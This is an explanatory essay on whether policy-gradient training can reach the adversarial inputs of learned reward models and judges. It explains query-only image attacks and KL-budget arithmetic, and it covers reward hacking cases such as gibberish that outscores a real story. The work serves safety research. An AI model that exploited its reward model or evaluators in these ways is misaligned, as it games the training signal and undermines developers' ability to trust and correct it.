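# Can policy optimization reach the adversarial inputs of a learned objective?

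## Learned objectives, adversarial inputs and the outputs a policy can produce

A learned objective is a trained model whose output serves as the target for training another system. Engineers use one when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a rule for it, as with a helpful summary or a neatly folded shirt. They collect judgements of examples, fit a model to those judgements, and train the second system to raise the model's score. The model is usually a neural network, and neural networks make gross errors on certain inputs that a person would find unremarkable or meaningless. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described such inputs for image classifiers in 2013, and they constructed them deliberately, with full access to the network. It is less clear that a system in training, which has no such access, would arrive at them by itself.

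### Classifiers, reward models and policies

A classifier takes an input such as a photograph and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. A safety classifier might have two labels, "harmful" and "harmless", while a success classifier estimates the probability that a robot completed its task. To train a classifier, engineers run it on many labelled examples and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs match the labels.

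A reward model returns a score instead of a label. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models from preferences, describes the usual way to train one. Human or AI annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A language model with a small extra output layer then learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Only differences between scores are meaningful. If two responses score the same, the model predicts that an annotator is equally likely to prefer either, and if the scores differ by 2, it predicts about an 88% chance that the annotator would prefer the higher-scoring one. A score of +17 from one reward model therefore can't be compared with a +17 from another.

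The policy is the system being trained, and is best seen as a probability distribution over outputs, given an input. For a chatbot, the input is a prompt and the output is a response. The model writes the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. In each step of reinforcement learning, the policy samples several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's weights makes the responses that scored above average more probable and the others less probable.

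This method, called policy gradient, takes the gradient of the policy's own probabilities and multiplies it by the score. The name can mislead, because the update never differentiates the reward model. Training starts from a base policy, usually a language model that already writes fluent text and follows instructions, whereas a program learning a simple control task would start from random moves.

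Other kinds of scorer can replace the reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trained reward models, fixed rules that check a final answer, and language models prompted to act as judges, and treats all three as proxies for a true reward that is unavailable during training. Like a reward model, a judge is a learned objective, because a trained network produces its verdicts. A fixed rule can also be a bad proxy, but it isn't learned.

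### How an attacker flips a label

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the standard demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The attacker has a copy of an image classifier, including its weights, and a photograph that it labels correctly. For every pixel, the attacker computes whether slightly brightening or darkening it would increase the classifier's error. These sensitivities make up the input gradient, which takes a single backward pass through the network to compute. The attacker then shifts all the pixels at once by the same tiny amount, each in the direction that increases the error. Against GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, a shift of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, changed the label from "panda" to "gibbon" while the picture looked the same. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*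 (2019), a review, describes a variant in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance and moves the pixels towards it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that taking many small steps works even better than taking one large step.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy use a linear model to explain why such a small change is enough. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are *n* inputs, the weights have average size *m*, and the attacker moves each input by *ε* in the right direction, the sum shifts by *ε* × *m* × *n*. The total shift grows with the number of inputs, even though each change is invisible. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of *n*. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so if the weights are of similar size, an aimed change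 moves the sum nearly 390 times as far as a typical random one. Real networks are not exactly linear, so this is only a rough guide to how much the gradient helps an attacker.

An adversarial input is an input found by optimization that a learned objective scores very differently from the intended standard, which is the verdict the objective's designers would give on inspection. A white-box attack uses the target's weights and gradients. A query-only attack, which much of the literature calls black-box or zeroth-order, uses only the target's outputs for the inputs it submits.

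### From attacks to training

The worry about training starts from these attacks and runs as follows:

1. Learned objectives have adversarial inputs.
2. Optimization against an objective searches for whatever scores high on it.
3. So training against a learned objective will find its adversarial inputs.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, makes a similar argument. It calls the learned objective a "helper" and the policy the "main system", and points out that when the helper supplies the training signal, training rewards the main system for exploiting it. In a table of ratings that it admits are subjective, the essay rates the main system's incentive to exploit a learned reward model as "high" and its ability to do so as only "medium". It also concedes that the adversary may in practice be "a relatively stupid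 optimization process" such as gradient descent.

The first two statements may both be true without implying the third, because a policy can have an incentive to find adversarial inputs but lack the ability. The phrase "searches for whatever scores high" describes searches of vastly different power. A policy in training receives one number per response, with no information about which token to change, or in which direction, to raise that number.

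A policy can submit only outputs in its output space for scoring, whereas an image attacker can edit every pixel independently. A chatbot submits sequences of tokens, and a robot submits motor commands. If a camera films the result and a classifier judges success from the footage, the robot can affect the image only through the physics of the room, so no motor command can set a chosen pixel to a chosen value.

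Training starts from a base policy that puts almost all of its probability on ordinary outputs, so at first the reward model scores almost nothing else. Lambert reports experiments in which reinforcement learning disturbed a model's earlier skills less than imitation of a fixed dataset did. He attributes this to the policy learning from its own samples, which means it gets updates only for outputs it was already fairly likely to write. The same mechanism should also slow the drift towards bizarre outputs.

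It does not necessarily stop the drift, however, because every round of training samples from the policy that the previous round produced, so small moves accumulate. Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far the trained policy's distribution has moved from the base policy's. It is zero when the two are identical and large when the trained policy often writes things that the base policy would hardly ever write. Its unit is the nat, which uses the natural logarithm where the bit uses base 2. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when nothing limited it.

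### Expressible, found, retained

"Exploit" is the broader term for any output that scores high on the learned objective and badly on the intended standard, however it was discovered. Whether training reaches a given exploit depends on three conditions. First, the exploit must be expressible, meaning that the policy can produce it. Second, the search must find it, either by sampling it directly or by reaching it through intermediate outputs that score progressively better. Third, the exploit must be retained, meaning that training keeps the behaviour after the first success.

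*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. One response repeats "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among punctuation marks and scraps of several languages. A reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, scored this response at +43.75 and a proper story by the language model GPT-5 at +30.63. This shows that the exploit exists, but not whether a chatbot in ordinary training would ever come to write it.

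The string is expressible, almost trivially. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability above zero, so every string that fits the length limit has some chance of appearing. (Some sampling settings discard the least probable tokens, and those settings could rule it out.)

Finding such a string is much harder. Suppose, generously, that a fluent model would write each of its first twenty tokens with a chance of one in a thousand. The chance of all twenty is then one in 10^60, and no training run draws nearly that many samples. The policy could instead reach the string gradually, but only if slightly odd responses score a little better than normal ones and odder responses score better still. Zhang and colleagues also scored sequences of random tokens, which averaged −3.42 against +17.48 for GPT-5's answers, and no random sequence outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same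 prompt. This reward model therefore scores gibberish badly in general and overrates only a particular kind. If a policy began to lose its fluency, its score would probably fall first.

Zhang and colleagues got their policy into this region by changing which reward-model inputs it could easily produce. They put a fixed substitution between the policy and the reward model that replaced each token the policy wrote with another before scoring, so fluent writing reached the reward model as nonsense. They also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the base policy. With these changes, reinforcement learning on the scores alone was enough. This is good evidence that a policy can find exploits without the input gradient when they are among the outputs it readily produces. It is weaker evidence about an ordinary chatbot, since every policy they trained had a substitution.

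If an ordinary run did stumble on the string, several things could still prevent training from keeping it. Many training set-ups subtract a KL penalty from the reward, and Lambert notes that the usual form of this penalty is large for outputs that the base policy gave very low probability, as it did this string. The developers might also collect fresh human comparisons during training and update the reward model, and annotators would mark the gibberish down. Or somebody might read a sample and stop the run. But these safeguards are optional. Ackermann and colleagues observe that recent projects have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, and they warn that dropping it with a reward model or a judge invites reward hacking, the common name for a policy's use of exploits.

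An exploit here can be an isolated odd input like this string or a broad bias, such as a reward model's tendency to score long responses higher. The two kinds differ greatly in how easily they meet the conditions. Responses to the same prompt vary in length, so a policy samples the length exploit in almost every batch, and padded text is still fluent text that the base policy might have written.

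### What kinds of evidence there are

Calculation can show how many samples a search needs to hit an output of a given probability, or how many queries it takes to make up for a missing gradient. The results hold for any model that meets the assumptions, but the assumptions are the weak part. The one-in-a-thousand figure above, for example, was a guess.

In a controlled attack, researchers optimize inputs directly against a learned objective. This shows that exploits exist and how much effort it takes to find them. Such attacks reveal more about policies when researchers remove the attacker's advantages one at a time, for instance by withholding the gradient or allowing only fluent text. A trained adversary is closer to the real situation because the attacker is itself a policy. Zhang and colleagues built one. When a trained adversary succeeds, it shows that reinforcement learning can reach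 adversarial inputs under some set-up, though usually one designed to make success likely.

Ordinary training runs are the most direct evidence, since nobody in them is trying to produce an exploit. Researchers check whether a rise in the learned score is real by comparing it with a trusted score, called the gold reward. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold reward because human labels were too expensive. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models. The gold reward rose at first, but later it fell while the learned score kept climbing. This later phase is called overoptimization. Ackermann and colleagues show a comparable collapse in a small model that learned grade-school mathematics from a language-model judge, even though the judge could see the correct answers. A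 falling gold reward shows that the policy has retained some kind of exploit, but not whether the exploit is an isolated string or a broad bias. The gold reward in the experiment by Gao and colleagues was also a neural network and made errors of its own.

The remaining kind of evidence is argument about whether a training process resembles an attacker and whether a more capable policy would resemble one more closely. The FAR.AI ratings belong to this kind. Only argument can address systems nobody has built yet, but it is also the hardest kind of evidence to check.

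## Attacks that see only scores, and policy gradient as one of them

A policy in training gets a score for each output it submits, but not the input gradient that the standard attack on image classifiers uses. Withholding that gradient doesn't guarantee that a learned objective is safe from its own adversarial inputs, because attacks can succeed with scores alone. Researchers have been fooling image classifiers this way since at least 2017, and one common family of their attacks estimates the missing gradient with the same formula as policy gradient.

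### One formula in two fields

Let p(x) be the probability that a policy produces the output x, and r(x) the score of that output. Training tries to raise the expected score E[r(x)], which is the sum of p(x) r(x) over all possible outputs. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes. The parameters affect p but not r, so

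∇E[r(x)] = Σ r(x) ∇p(x)

Nobody can compute this directly, because the sum runs over every output the policy could ever produce. But the derivative of log p(x) is ∇p(x) divided by p(x), which means that ∇p(x) = p(x) ∇ log p(x). Substituting this gives

∇E[r(x)] = Σ p(x) r(x) ∇ log p(x) = E[r(x) ∇ log p(x)]

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs, so a training program can estimate it by sampling outputs, multiplying each one's score by ∇ log p(x) and taking the mean. For a language model, log p(x) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, which the program can differentiate because it has the policy's weights. The formula uses the score only as a number, so it is the same whether the score comes from a neural network, a rule or a person.

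Now take a much simpler policy, one that outputs a fixed image *θ* plus random noise. Each pixel value follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with its mean at *θ* and variance σ². The policy's parameters are the pixel values of *θ* themselves. For a Gaussian, log p(x) equals −|x − θ|²/2σ² plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to *θ* is (x − θ)/σ². The policy gradient becomes

∇E[r(x)] = E[r(x)(x − θ)]/σ²

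To use this, an attacker makes noisy copies of an image, gets a score for each, multiplies each noise pattern by its score, and averages the results. For example, suppose an image has one pixel with brightness 0.5, σ is 0.1, and the two samples are 0.6 and 0.4, which score 3 and 1. The products r(x)(x − θ) are 0.3 and −0.1, their mean is 0.1, and dividing by σ² = 0.01 gives a slope of 10. Measuring the slope directly, as a change of 2 in the score over a change of 0.2 in brightness, also gives 10.

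This estimator comes from natural evolution strategies, a general method for optimizing functions without derivatives. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used it to attack image classifiers in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). Their derivation follows the same steps as the one above, and they credit it to Wierstra and colleagues (2014). *AdvFlow* (2020), another paper on query-only image attacks, calls the step with the logarithm the "log-likelihood trick".

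Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, proved that the match is exact. Score-only optimizers usually subtract the unperturbed input's score from each perturbed input's score. In reinforcement learning, a number subtracted from every score is called a baseline. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, because ∇ log p(x) averages to zero, but it can make the estimate much less noisy. With the unperturbed score as the baseline, the usual Gaussian estimator is identical to REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992. Qiu and colleagues call the connection "previously unrecognized", which seems too strong given the 2018 derivation, though their treatment of the baseline makes the connection more precise.

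When a reward model gives one score to a whole response, the response can count as a single action, so the "single-step" in the paper's title can cover this case too.

They also used the connection to build a faster attack. On a classifier of handwritten digits, a standard score-only attack needed about 6,530 iterations to succeed. Replacing the baseline with the average of recent scores cut this to about 3,260, and reusing old samples cut it to about 1,100. With a different rule for turning gradient estimates into updates, the count fell from 2,330 to 856. Language-model training already compares each response with the average for its batch, so it benefits from a similar baseline.

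As σ shrinks, the Gaussian estimate approaches the scorer's true input gradient. With enough samples, a policy that emits slightly noisy images would therefore carry out a gradient attack without access to that gradient.

### What the missing gradient costs

We can estimate how many samples are enough by returning to a linear score over the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image, with every weight either +1 or −1. Moving every number by *e* in the direction the gradient gives raises the score by 150,528*e*. Moving each one by *e* up or down at random typically shifts the score by √150,528 × *e*, or about 388*e*, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

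From a single query, the attacker learns whether a random step raised or lowered the score, and can reverse a step that lowered it. The first query therefore moves the score roughly 1/388 as far as the gradient would. With more queries, the attacker can average many random steps, weighted by their scores, and move each pixel value in the direction of the average. If the number of queries *N* is well below the number of pixel values, this moves the score by roughly 0.8 × √(150,528 × *N*) × *e*. Progress grows with the square root of the number of queries. An attacker needs about 24 queries to get 1% of the shift the gradient would give, and about 2,400 to get 10%. Getting all of it takes about as many queries as there are pixel values, since the attacker would have to learn the gradient's sign at every pixel value.

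So the number of queries depends mostly on how much of the full shift the attack needs. Goodfellow and colleagues flipped the panda's label by changing every pixel value by 0.007. Many later experiments allow changes of up to 0.05, about seven times as much. If the score were linear, an attacker with that allowance would need 14% of the full shift to flip the label, which would take about 4,600 queries.

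This is only a rough guide, because real classifiers aren't linear and real attacks re-estimate the direction as they go. But it explains how an attacker can succeed with far fewer queries than there are pixel values, and why attacks without the gradient need more queries but are still possible.

### How the query counts fell

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), the earliest large demonstration, estimated gradients by nudging one pixel value up, then down, and comparing the scores. Its hardest target was Inception-v3, an image classifier that takes 268,203 numbers as input, so a single full gradient would have required 536,406 queries. A whole attack can need hundreds of gradient steps.

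They made this practical by updating only 128 values at a time and searching over a coarse 32 by 32 pattern, which they then stretched to the size of the image. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, 88.9% of the attacks produced some wrong label within 384,000 queries. The distortion was about three times that of a white-box attack, though still hard to see.

Making a classifier give a wrong label chosen in advance is harder than making it give any wrong label. Chen and colleagues picked a photograph of a bagel that had resisted their easier attack and made the classifier label it "grand piano". The classifier had originally given that label a probability of 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded after about 3.9 million queries, and it failed when they searched without starting from a coarse pattern and refining it.

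A year later, Ilyas and colleagues attacked the same classifier with the Gaussian estimator, using 50 noisy copies per estimate. They chose a random wrong label as the target for each of 1,000 photographs and allowed no pixel value to change by more than 0.05. The attack succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries, about 4% of the number of pixel values in a photograph.

*Prior Convictions* (2018) shows that if an attacker knows nothing in advance about the gradient, a standard least-squares estimate from random probes is essentially the best possible, and that existing attacks were already close to it. Reducing queries much further therefore required prior knowledge about the gradient. Attackers have some, because the gradient changes little from one step to the next and neighbouring pixels tend to matter in similar ways. An attack that used both facts improved success and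 query efficiency by a factor of two to six.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) dropped gradient estimation. The attack starts by laying randomly coloured vertical stripes over the image. It then repeatedly picks a random square, shifts its colour as far as the limit allows, and keeps the change if the score moves the right way. Against ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, it caused a wrong label for every image the classifier had originally got right, using 73 queries on average. Against VGG-16, an older design, the median was a single query, because the initial stripes were enough for at least half of the images.

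Their comparison of variants separates the effect of random search from that of knowledge about the target. When they replaced the squares with randomly scattered pixels, gave each pixel value its own random sign and removed the stripes, the attack on ResNet-50 still never failed and needed 393 queries on average. Random trial and error with a score was therefore enough to defeat this classifier. Knowing which patterns disturb this kind of network reduced the number of queries by a factor of about five.

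Reinforcement learning can also train the attacker. In *Adversarial Agents*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that looks at an image and the classifier's current output, then changes five pixel values by up to 0.05 each. Its reward is the resulting fall in the classifier's confidence in the true label. They trained it on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs, and tested it on 5,000 others. It fooled a ResNet-50 classifier on 59% of the unseen images, with 315 queries per successful attack, compared with 53% and 335 queries for Square Attack.

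In Domico and colleagues' headline result, their agent succeeded 17 percentage points more often than the best rival, with 31% fewer queries. The test used photographs of house numbers, and the agent also distorted them more than Square Attack did (0.42 against 0.30). Another version of the agent, limited to the same distortion as Square Attack, led by 12 points in that test, but Square Attack had the higher success rate in two of the six combinations of classifier and dataset.

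Learning also contributed less than the set-up did. The environment discarded any change that did not lower the classifier's confidence, so even an untrained agent making random changes was running a random search. Training raised the success rate by at most 13.2%. The query counts exclude the queries the agent made during training.

| Attack | Target | Goal | Attacker sees | Allowed change | Queries | Success |
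|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, Chen and colleagues | Inception-v3, ImageNet | any wrong label | all scores | no fixed cap (mean distance 1.20) | up to 384,000 | 88.9% |
| Evolution strategies, Ilyas and colleagues | Inception-v3, ImageNet | chosen label | all scores | 0.05 per value | median 11,550 | 99.2% |
| Same | same | chosen label | top label and its score | 0.05 per value | median 49,624 | 93.6% |
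| Same | same | chosen label | top label only | 0.05 per value | median 2.7 million | 90% |
| Square Attack, Andriushchenko and colleagues | Inception-v3, ImageNet | any wrong label | all scores | 0.05 per value | mean 197 | 99.7% |
| Same | ResNet-50, ImageNet | any wrong label | all scores | 0.05 per value | mean 73 | 100% |
| Trained agent, Domico and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | any wrong label | all scores | distance of 0.30 | mean 315 | 59% |
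| HopSkipJump, as Domico and colleagues ran it | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | any wrong label | top label only | distance of 0.30 | mean 681 | 31% |

("Distance" here is the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values.)

The 2025 figures look worse than those from 2019 mainly because the limit on distortion was much tighter. The 2025 limit was a distance of 0.30. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 0.005 per value, or roughly a ninth of the ImageNet limit. Square Attack and the distance-capped agent both needed about 250 to 350 queries per success across the 2025 tests, and both often failed. The large reductions in queries came between 2017 and 2019. Square Attack was more than five years old by 2025 but was still the strongest of the three existing methods that Domico and colleagues tried.

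### When the attacker gets only a verdict

An attacker who sees only a label can still construct a score. Ilyas and colleagues fed the classifier 50 randomly perturbed copies of the current image and counted how often the target label ranked first. Each result is all or nothing, but the fraction of successes varies smoothly, so the attack can increase it step by step. The attack needed a median of 2.7 million queries, over 230 times as many as with full scores.

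The label-only attack also has to start from a picture that already has the target label. It then gradually blends in the picture that the result is meant to resemble, while keeping the label. If it started from the ordinary picture, nearly every perturbed copy would lack the target label and the count would stay at zero. The same approach worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores of unclear meaning for a handful of labels. Ilyas and colleagues started from a photograph of a dog and ended with a picture that looked like a group of skiers but that the service labelled "dog".

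Later decision-only attacks need fewer queries, at least when any wrong label counts as success. In the 2025 tests on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump averaged 681 queries, about twice as many as Square Attack, but it fooled the classifier on only 31% of images.

A policy trained on pass/fail verdicts is in much the same position as the label-only attacker. It samples many outputs, and policy gradient raises the fraction that pass. If none pass, the verdicts give no direction for improvement, so the probability of an exploit before training starts matters a great deal.

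### Borrowed gradients and hidden gradients

Attackers can also use the gradient of another model. They collect the target's outputs on a set of inputs, train a substitute model to reproduce them, and run a white-box attack on the substitute. The resulting images often cause errors in the target too, even when the two models have different architectures or training data. Chen and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar tasks respond to their inputs in a similar, locally linear way, so the same small perturbation changes the outputs of all of them.

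Transfer takes few resources but is unreliable. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a one-step gradient attack on a substitute fooled the real classifier 76.1% of the time when any wrong label counted as success, but only 11.5% of the time when the attack had to produce a label chosen in advance. Attacks that queried the real classifier directly succeeded 100% and 96.8% of the time, respectively. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a commercial classifier in which only 18% of the images aimed at a chosen label transferred, even though the attackers used several substitutes at once.

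Ordinary policy gradient does not train a substitute for the reward model, but some robot control algorithms do something close to this. They train a critic network to predict the eventual score from the robot's action, then adjust the policy by following the critic's gradient. The policy therefore follows an input gradient, but only that of the critic's imperfect copy of the objective.

Past defences against image attacks give another reason not to rely on a missing gradient for protection. Around 2018, many proposed defences tried to stop attackers by making the classifier's gradient useless to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined eight defences that had been accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and that claimed, without formal proof, to withstand white-box attacks. Seven of them relied on gradients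 that were missing, random or numerically unusable, and the paper's attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. That step has no useful derivative, because a small change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit. Its paper reported 50% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues ran the classifier forwards as normal but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but good enough to reduce accuracy to 1% with half the permitted distortion. To attack defences that added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

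These defences failed because they hid the gradients that lead to the classifier's errors without removing the errors. A score-only attack doesn't need those gradients. Athalye and colleagues list query-only attacks beating white-box ones as a warning sign, because a white-box attacker has strictly more information and should never do worse. Andriushchenko and colleagues found this in a digit classifier with masked gradients. A gradient attack with 100 restarts left it 59.8% accurate, while a single run of Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 16.7% under the same perturbation limit.

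Of the eight defences, only adversarial training did not depend on obfuscated gradients. In this method, engineers attack the classifier during training and teach it the correct labels for the attacked inputs. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

A developer gains little by putting a non-differentiable step in front of a reward model, because policy gradient never differentiates the reward model. Random noise in the scores would slow training, but the noise averages out over samples. Judging by the label-only results, putting less information in each score should slow the search for adversarial inputs more, though it would also slow the learning that the developer wants.

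### Where a language policy differs from an image attacker

The two formulas match exactly for a policy that emits noisy images. Its parameters are the pixels, so every update moves the output itself along the estimated gradient of the score. A language model's parameters are its weights, and its outputs are discrete tokens. No sentence lies an arbitrarily small distance from another, so shrinking the noise around a sentence can't turn the estimate into an input gradient. Swapping one token for another is a jump, and the score after one jump may be little help in predicting the score after the next. The theorem of Qiu and colleagues therefore doesn't show that training a chatbot amounts to a gradient attack on its reward model. It does mean that if such training never finds adversarial inputs, the missing gradient can't be the whole explanation.

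Text has far fewer parts than an image, which should help the policy. A 500-token response involves 500 choices, compared with 150,528 pixel values. If the tokens' contributions to the score added up and were similar in size, about 500 samples would be enough to distinguish one helpful token's effect from the noise of the others. But some of those samples would have to contain the token, and the policy tests a token only when it happens to generate it, while an image attacker can set any pixel to any value on the first query.

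Good first guesses also account for much of the speed of the most efficient image attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes and squares because convolutional networks are sensitive to them. A policy's first guesses come from its base policy, which nobody designed to expose a reward model's weaknesses.

A policy is probably limited more by the number of queries it gets per prompt than by the total. A training run with 2,000 steps and 1,024 responses per step would collect about two million scores, while Ilyas and colleagues typically needed only 11,550, but they used all of those on one photograph. If each training step covered 64 prompts, every prompt would get 16 scores per visit, which is hardly enough to tune an exploit to that prompt alone. An exploit that works across many prompts has a big advantage, because the policy uses the same weights for all of them and the scores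 from each prompt reinforce the exploit. This should push training towards broad biases in the reward model rather than isolated strings.

Some attacks on image classifiers carry over from one input to another. Chen and colleagues mention earlier work in which a single fixed perturbation fooled a classifier on most of the images it was added to. The agent that Domico and colleagues trained did as well on new CIFAR-10 images as on the ones it had trained on, with 59% success against 55% for ResNet-50, so a policy with shared weights can learn a general way of attacking. But the agent had advantages that a chatbot lacks. It edited pixels directly and saw the classifier's output after every edit, often hundreds of times for one image. A chatbot in ordinary training submits a finished response and can't revise it after seeing the score.

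An image attacker needs only one input that falls just across the border between two labels. A reward model has no such border, so to survive training, an exploit has to keep outscoring the policy's good responses even as they improve. Zhang and colleagues' policies did this with the help of token substitution.

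## How probable an exploit must be before training can find it

A policy learns only from outputs it samples, so training can miss an exploit because the policy never samples it. Many training set-ups limit the KL divergence from the base policy. This limit rules out policies that are too far away, but training may still be unable to find a particular policy within it. For rare exploits, finding a policy that uses the exploit is harder than staying within the limit.

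### What a KL budget allows

Suppose the base policy produces an exploit, or any of a set of similar exploits, with probability *p*, and the trained policy produces it with probability *q*. The KL divergence between the two policies is then at least

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) nats.

A policy achieves this minimum by multiplying the probability of every exploit in the set by the same factor, greater than one, and the probability of everything else by a single factor less than one. Any further change puts the policy above the minimum.

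If the base policy writes an exploit once in a billion responses and the trained policy writes it half the time, the first term is 0.5 × ln(5 × 10^8), or 10.0, and the second is about −0.35, so the minimum is 9.7 nats. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-n, which draws *n* responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. With 60,000 responses, it moved about 10 nats from the base policy. A budget large enough for that would also allow a policy that writes a one-in-a-billion exploit half the time.

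The figure of 10 nats comes from the formula ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The derivation uses *u*, the probability that a random response scores lower than a given one. For a random response, *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of *n* random responses, *u* has density *n* *u*^(*n* − 1), and averaging the logarithm of that density over best-of-*n* responses gives the formula.

The derivation assumes that scores never tie and that the same response never comes up twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. If the most likely response has probability *δ*, the formula is too high by at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)*δ*. With 60,000 samples and no response more likely than 10^−11, the error is at most 0.07 nats, so the formula is accurate enough for long answers.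 It is far too high for short ones. If the policy has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large *n* gets.

### What sampling finds

A run of 1,000 steps with 512 responses per step draws 512,000 samples. The table shows how many of them would contain an exploit and how much KL divergence it would take to make that exploit half of all outputs. The figures apply if nothing else in training changes the exploit's probability.

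| Probability under the base policy | Minimum KL to reach one half | Expected hits in 512,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 nats | 5,120 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 nats | 51 |
| 1 in a million | 6.2 nats | 0.5 |
| 1 in a billion | 9.7 nats | 0.0005 |
| 1 in a trillion | 13.1 nats | 0.0000005 |

Making an exploit ten times rarer adds only 1.15 nats to the KL divergence it requires but cuts the expected number of times the run samples the exploit by a factor of ten. The run has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of sampling the one-in-a-billion exploit at all. It would need 693 million samples for an even chance.

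Training would be slow to find a rare exploit even if it used the exact policy gradient instead of estimating it from samples. Suppose the policy has one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of producing the exploit, and the exploit scores Δ higher than everything else. Following the gradient changes the exploit's probability *p* at a rate of Δ*p*²(1 − *p*)². One factor of *p* appears because a rare output contributes little to the average score, and the other because a change in log-odds hardly affects a tiny probability. From a small starting probability *p*, the time to reach one half is roughly 1/(Δ*p*), which is a billion units for this exploit if Δ is 1.

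Engineers run into the same problem when they want the policy to find a solution. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning on language models, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. The task was too hard for the base model, so every response in every group failed, and the policy had no differences in reward to learn from.

### Exploits that training can learn in parts

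Now suppose an exploit consists of nine features, such as a flattering opening, a numbered list and a confident closing line. Each appears independently in a tenth of the base policy's responses and adds one point to the score whether or not the others are present. All nine appear together with probability 0.1^9, again one in a billion.

Training can find this exploit easily. In a batch of 512 responses, each feature appears about 51 times, and the responses that contain it score one point higher on average. The other eight features add noise to that comparison, but averaging over 51 responses reduces it to about 0.13 points. A single batch is therefore enough to show that each of the nine features raises the score. By the equation above, raising a feature's probability from 0.1 to 0.93 takes about 31 units of time instead of a billion. Once every feature has a probability of 0.93, all nine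 appear together in about half the responses.

Each feature needs 1.9 nats on this route, for a total of 16.9 nats, compared with the minimum of 9.7. The route uses more KL because the policy also makes responses with seven or eight of the features more common. The exploit that training finds quickly therefore needs nearly twice as much KL as the one that is practically impossible to find. A limit of 12 nats would rule out this version of the easy-to-find exploit but permit the hard-to-find one.

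If the features earned reward only in groups of three, each group would have a probability of one in a thousand and would still appear about 512 times in the run. If they earned reward only when all nine were present, the expected number of hits would again be 0.0005. Intermediate reward therefore matters as much as rarity. Whether training will reach an exploit depends on how rare the next improvement is, starting from what the policy already writes. If the intermediate steps lower the score, as seems likely for the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found, the exploit is even harder to reach because training pushes the policy away from those steps.

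The example is deliberately easy, since real features interact and share weights. But experiments on hard tasks show a similar effect. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter language model programming puzzles in an invented language. The model solved none of them in 128 attempts each, and training with a reward for complete solutions made no progress. Rewarding the share of test cases passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than one complete solution in 10,000 responses. The researchers then continued training from that point, rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed to nearly 100%. Partial credit did not teach the full skill, but it made complete solutions common enough for the all-or-nothing reward to work.

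Intermediate reward can also come from other prompts. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked a small language model to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded, either with ordinary training or with three methods designed for scarce rewards. When half of the training problems had only five branches of five nodes, ordinary training eventually taught the model to solve the hard problems too.

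Not every easy problem helped. When the training data included two-branch networks, the model learned to check two branches and stop, and when it included two-node paths, the model learned to look up the answer directly. Neither strategy worked on the hard problems. These experiments used fixed rules that rewarded correct answers, but policy gradient also reinforces behaviour that earns an undeserved score. A few prompts on which an exploit is easy could therefore teach a policy an exploit that it would never have sampled on the other prompts, provided that the same behaviour works on both.

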